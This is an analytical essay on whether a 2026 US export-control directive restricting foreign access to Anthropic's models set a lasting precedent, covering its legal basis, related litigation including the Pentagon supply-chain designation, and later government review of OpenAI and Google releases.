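In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that government power grows quickly during a war or depression and then shrinks, but not all the way back to where it would otherwise have been. Officials keep some of their new powers, the laws they used stay on the books, and the public gets used to a larger role for the state. The government then enters the next crisis with more power. Higgs called this a ratchet, after the mechanism that lets a wheel turn in only one direction.

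A later government can use a law written for one emergency in a different one. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce with wartime enemies. In March 1933, with the country at peace, President Roosevelt relied on it to close the nation's banks during a financial panic. Congress later tried to limit such uses. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends each emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 set separate rules for economic measures in peacetime.

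The one-year limit on national emergencies is a weak sunset clause. A president can renew an emergency by publishing a short notice, while Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to end one against the president's wishes. Roughly forty national emergencies were in force at the start of 2025, and President Trump has declared several more since. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter responded to the hostage crisis in Iran. Many of these emergencies support sanctions that both parties favour, so presidents may have renewed them because they wanted to keep them. Even so, their survival shows that a time limit achieves little if the person who holds the power can also extend it.

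The export regulations behind the June directive depended on such an emergency for seventeen years. They had rested on the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress passed with an expiry date and extended several times. The Act lapsed in August 2001 when Congress failed to agree on a replacement. On 17 August, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency in Executive Order 13222. The threat he named was foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology once the Act had expired, so the gap in the law was itself a large part of the emergency. He used his powers under IEEPA to tell the Commerce Department to keep applying the existing regulations.

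Bush, Obama and Trump renewed that emergency every August, while companies kept applying for licences and BIS kept issuing them. In August 2018 Congress passed ECRA as part of the annual defence bill, which gave the regulations a permanent basis in statute. ECRA kept the existing rules and licences in force until officials changed them. Trump renewed the 2001 emergency again in 2019 because a few sanctions provisions of the old Act still depended on it.

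Increasing returns explain this better than the ratchet Higgs described, since presidents used emergency powers mainly to preserve an existing system, not to build a larger one. By 2001, exporters and officials had spent decades learning the regulations, and no president wanted to risk going without them. A temporary legal basis was enough to keep the practice going until Congress was ready to approve it.

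### Change by small steps

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen argue in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) that institutions also change gradually between crises, and they describe four ways this happens. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In layering, legislators add new rules while keeping the old ones. In drift, nobody updates a rule, and its effect changes because the world has changed. A compute threshold would drift if developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation. In conversion, officials put an existing rule to a new use without rewriting it.

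ECRA is a good example of layering. Congress left the old regulations alone and added new duties, including one to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that might need control. The June directive looks more like conversion, because the Commerce Department applied export rules to people using a model on Anthropic's servers.

Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where a rule gives officials wide discretion and opponents can do little to block them. They expect layering where opponents can protect the old rule and its wording leaves little room for interpretation. An is-informed letter gives officials wide discretion, and nobody outside the government can veto one before it takes effect. If Mahoney and Thelen are right, early restrictions on AI may have most of their influence through new uses of old powers, which don't require a vote, and a search limited to new AI statutes would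 miss these uses.

### Acting early, with little knowledge

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why governments usually can't get a policy right at the start, even if it will become harder to change later. When a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that control has become slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

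Scholars now call this Collingridge's dilemma. It applies to the restriction as well as the technology, because officials who act early know least about what their rule will do. Collingridge therefore recommended decisions whose errors would show up quickly and be easy to correct. A suspension of remote access is easy to correct, but its errors are harder to detect if officials keep their evidence secret.

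Remote access to AI models also differs from Collingridge's example of cars because controlling it doesn't become much harder technically as more people use a model, although it does become harder politically and commercially. The dilemma is more severe for published weights, because no later decision can recall them.

### How long do government decisions last?

Executive orders should be among the easiest decisions to reverse. A president can revoke or amend one by issuing another, as the political scientist Sharece Thrower points out on the law blog Notice & Comment. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), she studied how long orders issued between 1937 and 2013 survived. She found that presidents are more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors whose political views differ from theirs. She also expected orders to last longer if the other party controlled Congress when the president signed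 them, because such orders tend to be more moderate.

Even so, most orders survive. About three quarters of the nearly 6,500 that presidents issued between 1937 and January 2021 have never been formally revoked. A non-ceremonial order has about an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, and that chance is about 4.5 percentage points higher when the other party takes the White House.

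An order can stay on the books, however, after it has stopped having any effect. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, which the White House called "obsolete or inactive", and some had presumably meant nothing for years. An order's effects can also outlast its revocation. In 2015 President Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police forces, including tracked armoured vehicles. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but by then the authorities had scrapped much of the equipment, and the National Guard in Michigan had blown up old vehicles in target practice.

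Government spending programmes do not always last, contrary to common belief. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every domestic programme that the federal government created between 1971 and 2003, distinguishing those that ended from those that Congress had only merged or reorganised. Programmes were more likely to end when the party make-up of Congress had changed since it created them.

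Policy feedback may explain why some easily reversible decisions last anyway. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a mathematical model of presidents and interest groups to study groups too weak to get what they want from Congress. A sympathetic president can act alone on their behalf, which strengthens them and softens the opposition, so the policy may outlast that president, depending on the power of the groups involved. The June directive had few obvious beneficiaries, whereas the list of approved users for Mythos 5 gave more than 100 American institutions access that their competitors lacked. On this reasoning, the list is more likely than the directive to find defenders.

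None of these studies covers letters from an agency to a single company. Such letters are even easier to withdraw than executive orders, and they leave less of a public record for later officials to follow.

### Is path dependence just hindsight?

Critics say that scholars find path dependence too easily. Page (2006) observes in *Path Dependence* that the concept now covers almost any process in which someone can claim evidence of increasing returns. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* criticizes research on critical junctures on similar grounds, arguing that it is hard to know what researchers mean when they call an event critical without a clear theory of causes. A historian who knows the outcome can nearly always find an early decision that seems to have led to it.

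A simpler explanation for many long-lived rules is that they work. If governments keep restricting models because the models are still dangerous, the first restriction may have had no effect on the later ones. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis make a related argument about markets. They think serious, avoidable mistakes rarely last there because investors can profit from backing the better option. Pierson answers that politics has no equivalent of these investors. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that bad rules *can* persist, and someone who blames a particular rule on an early accident still has to provide evidence.

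The claim that an early decision bound later governments is worth making only if some evidence could count against it. The clearest such evidence would be a country that never took the early decision but adopted the same later rule at about the same time. That would suggest a common cause, such as a new capability that alarmed both governments. Path dependence would also be less likely if a later government dropped the policy easily, or if researchers found in the records that drafters had worked from a different source and barely discussed the earlier case.

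Capoccia and Kelemen recognise that comparisons between countries are weaker because governments watch one another. A later decision in London or Brussels may be a response to what happened in Washington. If two countries have similar rules, one may have copied the other, or both may have faced the same problem. Shared wording and references in official documents can help distinguish these explanations when dates alone are not enough.

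### Four tests

These mechanisms raise four questions about any early restriction, and the answer to each could weaken the case for expecting a lasting precedent.

| Question | Sense of precedent | Evidence of influence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did officials repeat it? | Practice | They use the same measure again and refer to the earlier case | They face a similar case and choose a different measure |
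| Did drafters copy it? | Template | A later rule contains the same definition, number or procedure | The later rule draws on another source |
| Did a court uphold it? | Legal | A ruling accepts the government's reading of the statute | A ruling rejects that reading |
| Did anyone reverse it? | Any of the three | It survives a change of government or a serious attempt at repeal | Officials or legislators abandon it and don't return to it |

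A government can lift a restriction and keep the power to impose it again. When Lutnick withdrew the June controls, he did not concede that the Commerce Department had lacked the authority to impose them.

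## Did existing law allow the government to do this?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions in the June directive, and no court has ruled on whether either one gave him the power he used. According to the Mayer Brown article on Mondaq, they were section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, the part of the Export Control Reform Act on emerging technologies, and section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, on foreign military intelligence. Both let the Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company. It is less clear that they cover a model that never leaves Anthropic's servers, or every foreign person in the world.

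### Interim controls on emerging technologies

Congress passed section 4817 in 2018, when many members worried that Chinese companies were acquiring new American technologies before officials had added them to the control list. The section requires the president to run a regular process in which several agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The agencies must allow time for public comment. They must also consider how far other countries have developed a technology and how controls would affect American research. The Commerce Secretary then controls exports of the identified technologies and may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

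Those words describe an is-informed letter almost exactly, which helps the government's case. AI is also an obvious candidate for control. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on fourteen categories of emerging technology, including AI and machine learning. Government lawyers could also argue that interim controls would be useless if officials had to finish a long consultation before using them.

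But the Secretary may control only technology "identified pursuant to" the interagency process, and a request for comments on AI in general doesn't identify a specific technology. Kessler's view that the June controls needed no interagency review is hard to reconcile with this requirement. He may have meant only that agencies need not review each letter once they have identified the technology. But there is no public evidence that they had identified general-purpose models like Fable 5 before 12 June.

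A model may not be "technology" in the legal sense either. ECRA defines the term as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, such as the drawings for a jet engine. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that Lutnick did not say which items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for. They add that if he was controlling the models themselves, it was the first time the Commerce Department had done so, since earlier controls covered only weights or source code.

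The government could answer by pointing to the models' output. If Fable 5 writes working code that exploits a software flaw, the customer receives know-how with an obvious offensive use, wherever the weights are stored. The regulations already control some technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets around a computer's defences. But this argument covers only a small share of what a model does, and the directive also stopped foreign customers from using Fable 5 for ordinary tasks such as translation. The controls on intrusion software also exclude technology that people exchange to report and fix vulnerabilities.

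The Secretary may not use Section 4817 to control what IEEPA, the emergency-powers law, protects as "information or informational materials", and this exception could matter in court. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania relied on that protection when they blocked the Commerce Department's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. A judge might treat a model's written answers, which look like informational material, differently from exploit code, which looks more like a tool.

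### Military intelligence

BIS wrote section 744.22 in January 2021 to keep American exports away from military-intelligence bodies in China, Russia and certain other countries. Under paragraph (b), BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because there is an "unacceptable risk" that such a body will obtain or use them.

This ground is easier for the government to use in one respect, because officials don't need to show that a model is an emerging technology. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported offensive capabilities give the finding of risk a factual basis. The risk also extends beyond the listed countries, because a Russian intelligence officer might use a stolen password or a front company in another country. A licence requirement that applied only in Russia and China would therefore be easy to evade.

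A licence requirement for everyone is much harder to justify. Mayer Brown's lawyers say it is "without precedent" to use these grounds to cover every foreign person, regardless of country or end use. If any chance of diversion were enough, BIS could require a licence for any product sold to any foreigner, and the regulation's list of countries would serve little purpose. The government's practical answer is that on 12 June nobody could tell an innocent customer from a front company. That would justify a pause of a few days better than an order that applied "until further notice".

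BIS had another rule available, Section 744.6, which restricts the services that Americans may provide to foreign military-intelligence bodies, even when the Americans export nothing. Lutnick could have used it without arguing that remote use is an export. But it would have let him block Anthropic's service only to customers like Russian military intelligence, so Anthropic could still have served a hospital in France.

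### Is remote use an export?

Both of Lutnick's grounds require an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. A customer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers. BIS had considered similar arrangements three times in advisory opinions, which tell companies how it reads the regulations.

In 2009 BIS advised that a company that lets customers run calculations on its computers over the internet is providing a service, which the regulations don't cover unless the company also sends the customer controlled software or technology. In 2011 it used the same reasoning to conclude that a cloud company is not the exporter of its customers' data, so it does not make a deemed export when its foreign network administrators handle that data. In 2014 BIS took a similar view of software that customers use remotely without downloading it. According to Mayer Brown's lawyers, companies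 across the industry have relied on these opinions. BIS still has them on its website.

In the government's defence, advisory opinions are not law. ECRA's definition of an export "includes" sending an item out of the country "in any manner", and the word "includes" means the definition could cover things it doesn't mention. BIS also wrote the opinions years before any software could find an unknown flaw and write the code to exploit it, and an agency may change its position when the facts change.

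Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), however, judges have decided for themselves what a statute means. They give more weight to an agency's reading if it has been consistent over many years. The June directive's reading was new and contradicted one that BIS had held since 2009.

The government has a stronger case when it comes to Anthropic's own staff. An engineer who works on a model's source code or training methods learns the kind of information the deemed-export rule covers, but an employee who only uses the finished model learns no more than a customer would.

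The Remote Access Security Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would amend ECRA to give BIS explicit authority over foreigners' remote access to controlled items. Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies that rent time on advanced American chips they cannot buy. Mayer Brown's lawyers treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this authority now, because Congress would not need to grant a power that BIS already had. The House passed an earlier version in 2024, but it did not become law.

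A pending bill is weak evidence of what an older statute means. Legislators sometimes propose a law just to remove doubt, and supporters of a bill in 2026 cannot establish what Congress meant in 2018. The Supreme Court has called a proposal that does not become law "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. The advisory opinions are better evidence, because they were BIS's view and Congress did not overturn them when it passed ECRA.

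### Why a court challenge is hard

Most lawsuits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge set aside an action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", exceeds the agency's authority or ignores required procedures. ECRA exempts export controls from nearly all of the APA, including its sections on public consultation and judicial review. A company that receives an is-informed letter therefore can't use the APA to challenge the officials' reasons for it.

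The company can still argue that officials acted *ultra vires*, or outside any power that the law gave them. Courts rarely agree, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard such a claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on a trade blacklist over forced labour in Xinjiang. Changji Esquel argued that ECRA did not allow controls for human-rights reasons. The court required it to show that the department had clearly violated a specific prohibition, and found that it probably could not.

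On that test, the argument that remote use is not an export might fail even if it is correct, because nothing in ECRA expressly forbids BIS from controlling remote use. The exception for informational materials could be more useful to a challenger because it is an express prohibition.

The exemption does not bar constitutional claims either. An American company could argue that the government violated its right to due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond, or that the order restricted speech. Foreign customers with no presence in the United States generally could not make either argument.

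### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not test any of these arguments against the June directive in court. It chose to work with the government instead of suing, according to a law firm's overview on Mondaq. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that builds litigation technology, challenged the directive instead. It filed its case (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

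Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under both ECRA and IEEPA. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

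The Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. By mid-November 2026, there was no known ruling on the directive or on whether the withdrawal had made the lawsuit moot. A case is moot when a court can no longer give the plaintiff any useful remedy. The directive Legion wanted the court to remove no longer exists, so the government has a simple argument for dismissal.

Legion could reply that the government should not be able to escape a lawsuit by temporarily stopping the conduct being challenged. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a US citizen continue his case over the No Fly List eight years after the government had taken him off it. The government had promised not to relist him based on the information it then had, but the court held that this did not rule out doing the same thing again. Lutnick promised less, since he withdrew the June controls without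 saying he would not reimpose them.

Another exception covers disputes that end before a court can decide them and are likely to happen again to the same plaintiff. Eighteen days is short, but Legion would also have to show a reasonable chance that a new order would cut it off again, and the next order might concern a different developer or a model Legion doesn't use. A judge could side with either party, though many would probably prefer to avoid a national-security question that no longer affects anyone.

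### TikTok v. Garland

If a case about access to a model reaches a decision, both sides will probably cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a 2024 law that in effect banned TikTok from the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the law restricted speech, then asked whether it served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. They used this moderately demanding test because Congress wanted to stop China collecting data on about 170 million American users, a reason that did not depend on what anyone said on the app. They gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security.

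The Commerce Department could argue that its concern in June was also unrelated to opinions, since it was trying to prevent cyberattacks. But Congress debated TikTok in public and gave ByteDance 270 days to sell, while Anthropic reportedly had ninety minutes to comply with a letter. The justices also based their decision on the public record, without the classified evidence the government filed, and there was almost no public record for the June directive.

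The court stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its ruling and did not consider whether using an AI model is speech. Some courts treated encryption source code as speech in the 1990s, but a model's answer to a customer differs from source code. The ruling would therefore give more support to a future Act of Congress on access to AI models than to another letter from the Commerce Secretary.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

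Courts have said much more about Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The dispute began before the June directive and concerned a different power. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for such warfare and thought existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

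Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and gave it three days to accept. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or declare it essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, thought the second threat undermined the first.

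Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also banned every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic received formal notices under two procurement statutes on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the department's risk assessment, emailed Anthropic about a new contract draft and said "we are very close here".

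Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), instead refers to "any person" and includes "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts because Congress sends FASCSA cases directly to the D.C. Circuit, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains.

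| Date in 2026 | Court | Designation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Section 3252 | Judge Lin temporarily blocked it, along with the orders of 27 February |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | The court refused to suspend it during the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Section 3252 | Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims |
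| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | The court upheld it by two votes to one |

AP (2026) reported that in March, Lin wrote that nothing in the statute supported the "Orwellian notion" that a US company could become a potential adversary by disagreeing with the government. The Justice Department appealed. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, without deciding whether it was lawful. The court weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

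Lin based her final ruling in August on a fuller record. She held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert sabotage, and that a supplier who argues openly about contract terms is not a saboteur. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models it had already delivered. Its main remaining reason was that the department could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin found this to be unlawful retaliation for speech, and held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to respond first.

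The department had also skipped steps that Congress and its own rules required. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, when it should have come from the under secretary for intelligence.

A month later, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit's majority that FASCSA does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority counted this as "manipulating" the product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). AP's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute. The judges also had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's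 "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

The two courts also drew different conclusions about Anthropic's control over its models. Lin found that the company could not see, change or switch off a model that the military was already using, and that the department tested each new version before approving it. Katsas was concerned about what Anthropic could train into the next version. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he thought the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Both judges could be right about the technology; they disagreed more about whether testing and ordinary purchasing rules were enough to manage the risk.

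The courts conflict more directly on the constitutional claims. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it also excused the lack of advance notice because the matter was urgent, noting that war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Lin had found no evidence of urgency.

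Supporters of the designation say the military must know what its tools will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an important supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker reason to call the supplier a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, warned that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk that label. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether the label could apply to a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

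On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The conflict with Lin's ruling on speech makes that argument harder to accept.

### How the designation differs from an access restriction

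The designation limits what the Defense Department buys and what its contractors use in their work for it, whereas the June directive limited what Anthropic could provide to private customers. Throughout the procurement dispute, someone in France could keep using Claude, and an American arms manufacturer could keep using it in its commercial business. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records the Justice Department's assurance that the section 3252 designation did not prevent contractors from using Claude outside their work for the Defense Department.

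Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" came closer to an access restriction, because it would have forced thousands of companies to choose between doing business with the military and with Anthropic. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised the ban, and Lin ruled it unlawful. The ruling helps AI companies because it stops officials from using their power over government purchasing to control private business in general.

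Courts can also examine a section 3252 designation much more closely than a directive under ECRA. Lin could ask for the government's reasons for the designation, and found most of them in a four-page memorandum. ECRA's exemption from the APA would prevent the same inquiry into the June directive. Her finding that the designation was "arbitrary and capricious" is therefore little help to a company that receives an is-informed letter, although her reasoning on speech and due process could still help it.

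### What legal precedent exists

The D.C. Circuit's ruling on FASCSA is the strongest legal precedent to come out of Anthropic's disputes with the government. Because Congress sends challenges under that statute to the same court, the court's broad reading of "manipulate" will apply to other suppliers unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) predicts that the ruling will matter for any domestic company whose restrictions on its technology conflict with what the government wants to do. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning on urgency and due process also binds the Washington trial court hearing Legion's case. Lin's ruling settles the section 3252 designation for now, but other judges don't have to follow it.

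None of these rulings decides whether the Commerce Department can restrict access to a commercial model. The June directive shows only that a Cabinet secretary once claimed that power and that Anthropic complied. Neither Anthropic's compliance nor the government's later withdrawal settled whether the claim was correct. Another company that gets a similar letter can still raise any argument that Anthropic did not test.

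Government lawyers may still cite the episode. Courts sometimes accept a doubtful reading of a statute when presidents have followed it for decades and Congress has known about it and not objected. One order that lasted eighteen days falls far short of that standard, but the argument would gradually become more plausible if the government sent more letters and Congress still did not object. Until a court rules, officials have the advantage over companies, because a letter takes effect immediately and a lawsuit takes months. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has "few clear limits".

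If Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, BIS will have much firmer authority over remote use. A judge may then never consider whether it had that authority in June 2026.

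## Did the United States treat later models the same way?

Two weeks after the June directive, OpenAI was ready to release a model with strong cyber capabilities. The Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI the kind of letter it had sent Anthropic, but the White House instead asked the company to start with a small group of customers, and OpenAI agreed. Public accounts of later releases also describe requests, reviews and voluntary agreements, and mention no second licence requirement. But BIS does not publish its letters to individual companies, so the public might never learn of one that a company quietly obeyed.

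### What the executive order promised

Officials already wanted to examine frontier models before the dispute over Fable 5 began. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced agreements in early May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An early draft of the executive order went further and would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In May, Trump declined to sign another draft that would have given the government 90 days with each model.

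The order he signed on 2 June is voluntary and shortens the period to 30 days at most. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the classified threshold for a covered frontier model. If the model does, the 30 days come before the limited release to jointly chosen trusted partners. The order sets no maximum for the limited release, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

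The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing or preclearance. The section therefore creates no licensing power, but it doesn't forbid officials from using a power they already have under another law. A later section preserves each department's existing legal authority and adds that nobody can enforce the order in court. Lutnick used his department's export-control authority ten days later.

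The order and the directive are legally compatible, but many observers saw a contradiction. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) concluded that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime it had disclaimed. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) made a similar point and said the regime could eventually affect other developers. A developer that had relied on the administration's assurances in early June had good reason to be more cautious by mid-June.

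### How the threat of an order changes a voluntary scheme

A company that declines a voluntary review normally risks little more than bad publicity. After 12 June, American developers also had to consider that the Commerce Department might take their models off the market.

Suppose a developer expects a limited release to delay its public launch by 13 days, and an export control to shut the model down for 19 days, as happened to Fable 5's public users. If every lost day costs the same, the developer should accept the delay when it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 13/19, or about 68%. But a day of shutdown after launch probably costs more than a day of delay before it, because customers have started to depend on the model. If it costs three times as much, the threshold falls to 13/57, or about 23%. These numbers are only illustrative, but by the same reasoning a developer might agree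 to a limited release even if it thinks an order is unlikely and nobody has threatened one.

An informal agreement also gives a court less to review than a letter does, because the government has issued no order and, formally, the company has limited its own product.

But developers may have other reasons to cooperate. Government testers can find flaws that a company missed, and a company that has worked with them is in a better position if something goes wrong. Anthropic had worked with US agencies for nearly two years before the directive. Cooperation after June therefore doesn't prove the directive caused it.

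### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three new models, on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. "At their request", it was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

News reports described a larger role for officials. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 partners. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Approving each customer gives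 officials the decision, rather than just the chance to object that they get from seeing a list of names. Altman's remark suggests that officials had the decision, though the evidence is a secondhand account of what he said internally.

OpenAI described a request and cited no legal order. The Next Web linked the arrangement to the executive order of 2 June. Officials did not finish the framework under that order until about five weeks later, so they were using its idea of jointly chosen partners before they had settled the rules.

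OpenAI presented the limited preview as a short-term step and warned that such gated access should not become the default, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*. The preview lasted 13 days. GPT-5.6 debuted publicly on 9 July (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

OpenAI had to delay a launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using. But officials say they pleaded with Anthropic for hours before they turned to export controls. If that account is right, they started with a request to both companies and sent an order only to the one that refused. Anthropic's side denies that it refused, so it is unclear whether the government treated OpenAI more gently.

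David Sacks, who had backed the June directive, objected to the request to OpenAI. He wrote on X that Trump had chosen a pro-innovation strategy a year earlier and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported. His objection mattered because he was a political ally with no obvious reason to embarrass the president.

### Who chooses the trusted partners?

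In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. ChinaTechNews republished the report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic had previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI those of Daybreak, its own cyber defence programme. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that both lists now needed government approval through a new programme called Gold Eagle.

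The executive order directed the Treasury to set up Gold Eagle, a cybersecurity clearinghouse, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order gives Gold Eagle no role in deciding who may use a model. CNBC attributed the claim that it would have that authority to one person familiar with the matter, according to Quartz (2026).

The claim is plausible because an organisation that patches widely used software is an obvious candidate for early access to a model that finds flaws. If officials did use the clearinghouse to approve customers, they were putting an existing body to a new use without rewriting its mandate, which Mahoney and Thelen call conversion. But the evidence that they used it this way is much weaker than the evidence for the GPT-5.6 request, which OpenAI confirmed.

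A White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves private companies' releases. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic's Most Powerful* quotes the official as saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it limited its launch at the government's request, or with Lutnick's remark on 30 June that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The official's claim may still be true in a formal sense, since OpenAI could have refused.

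Partner selection also gives officials influence over competition between customers. A bank that gets a powerful security tool weeks before its rivals gains an advantage, even if nobody intended to favour it. The administration denied being "in the business of picking winners and losers" in the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that officials could use their say over partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

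Not every review came with a restricted list. On 21 July, Google said it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Such early access is a lighter measure because officials can examine the model without making other customers wait.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials presented the framework to those three and other invited companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told them it would stay private. The executive order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official told Axios that the administration didn't have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified.

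Accounts of the meeting leave it unclear how firmly anyone committed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Forlini described the text as a draft and could not establish whether it was final. Neither report mentions a signing, and companies don't have to disclose that they use the framework.

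The public knows about the framework's contents from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions. Several officials would take part in each review, with no single agency in charge. The models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed records of who had used them.

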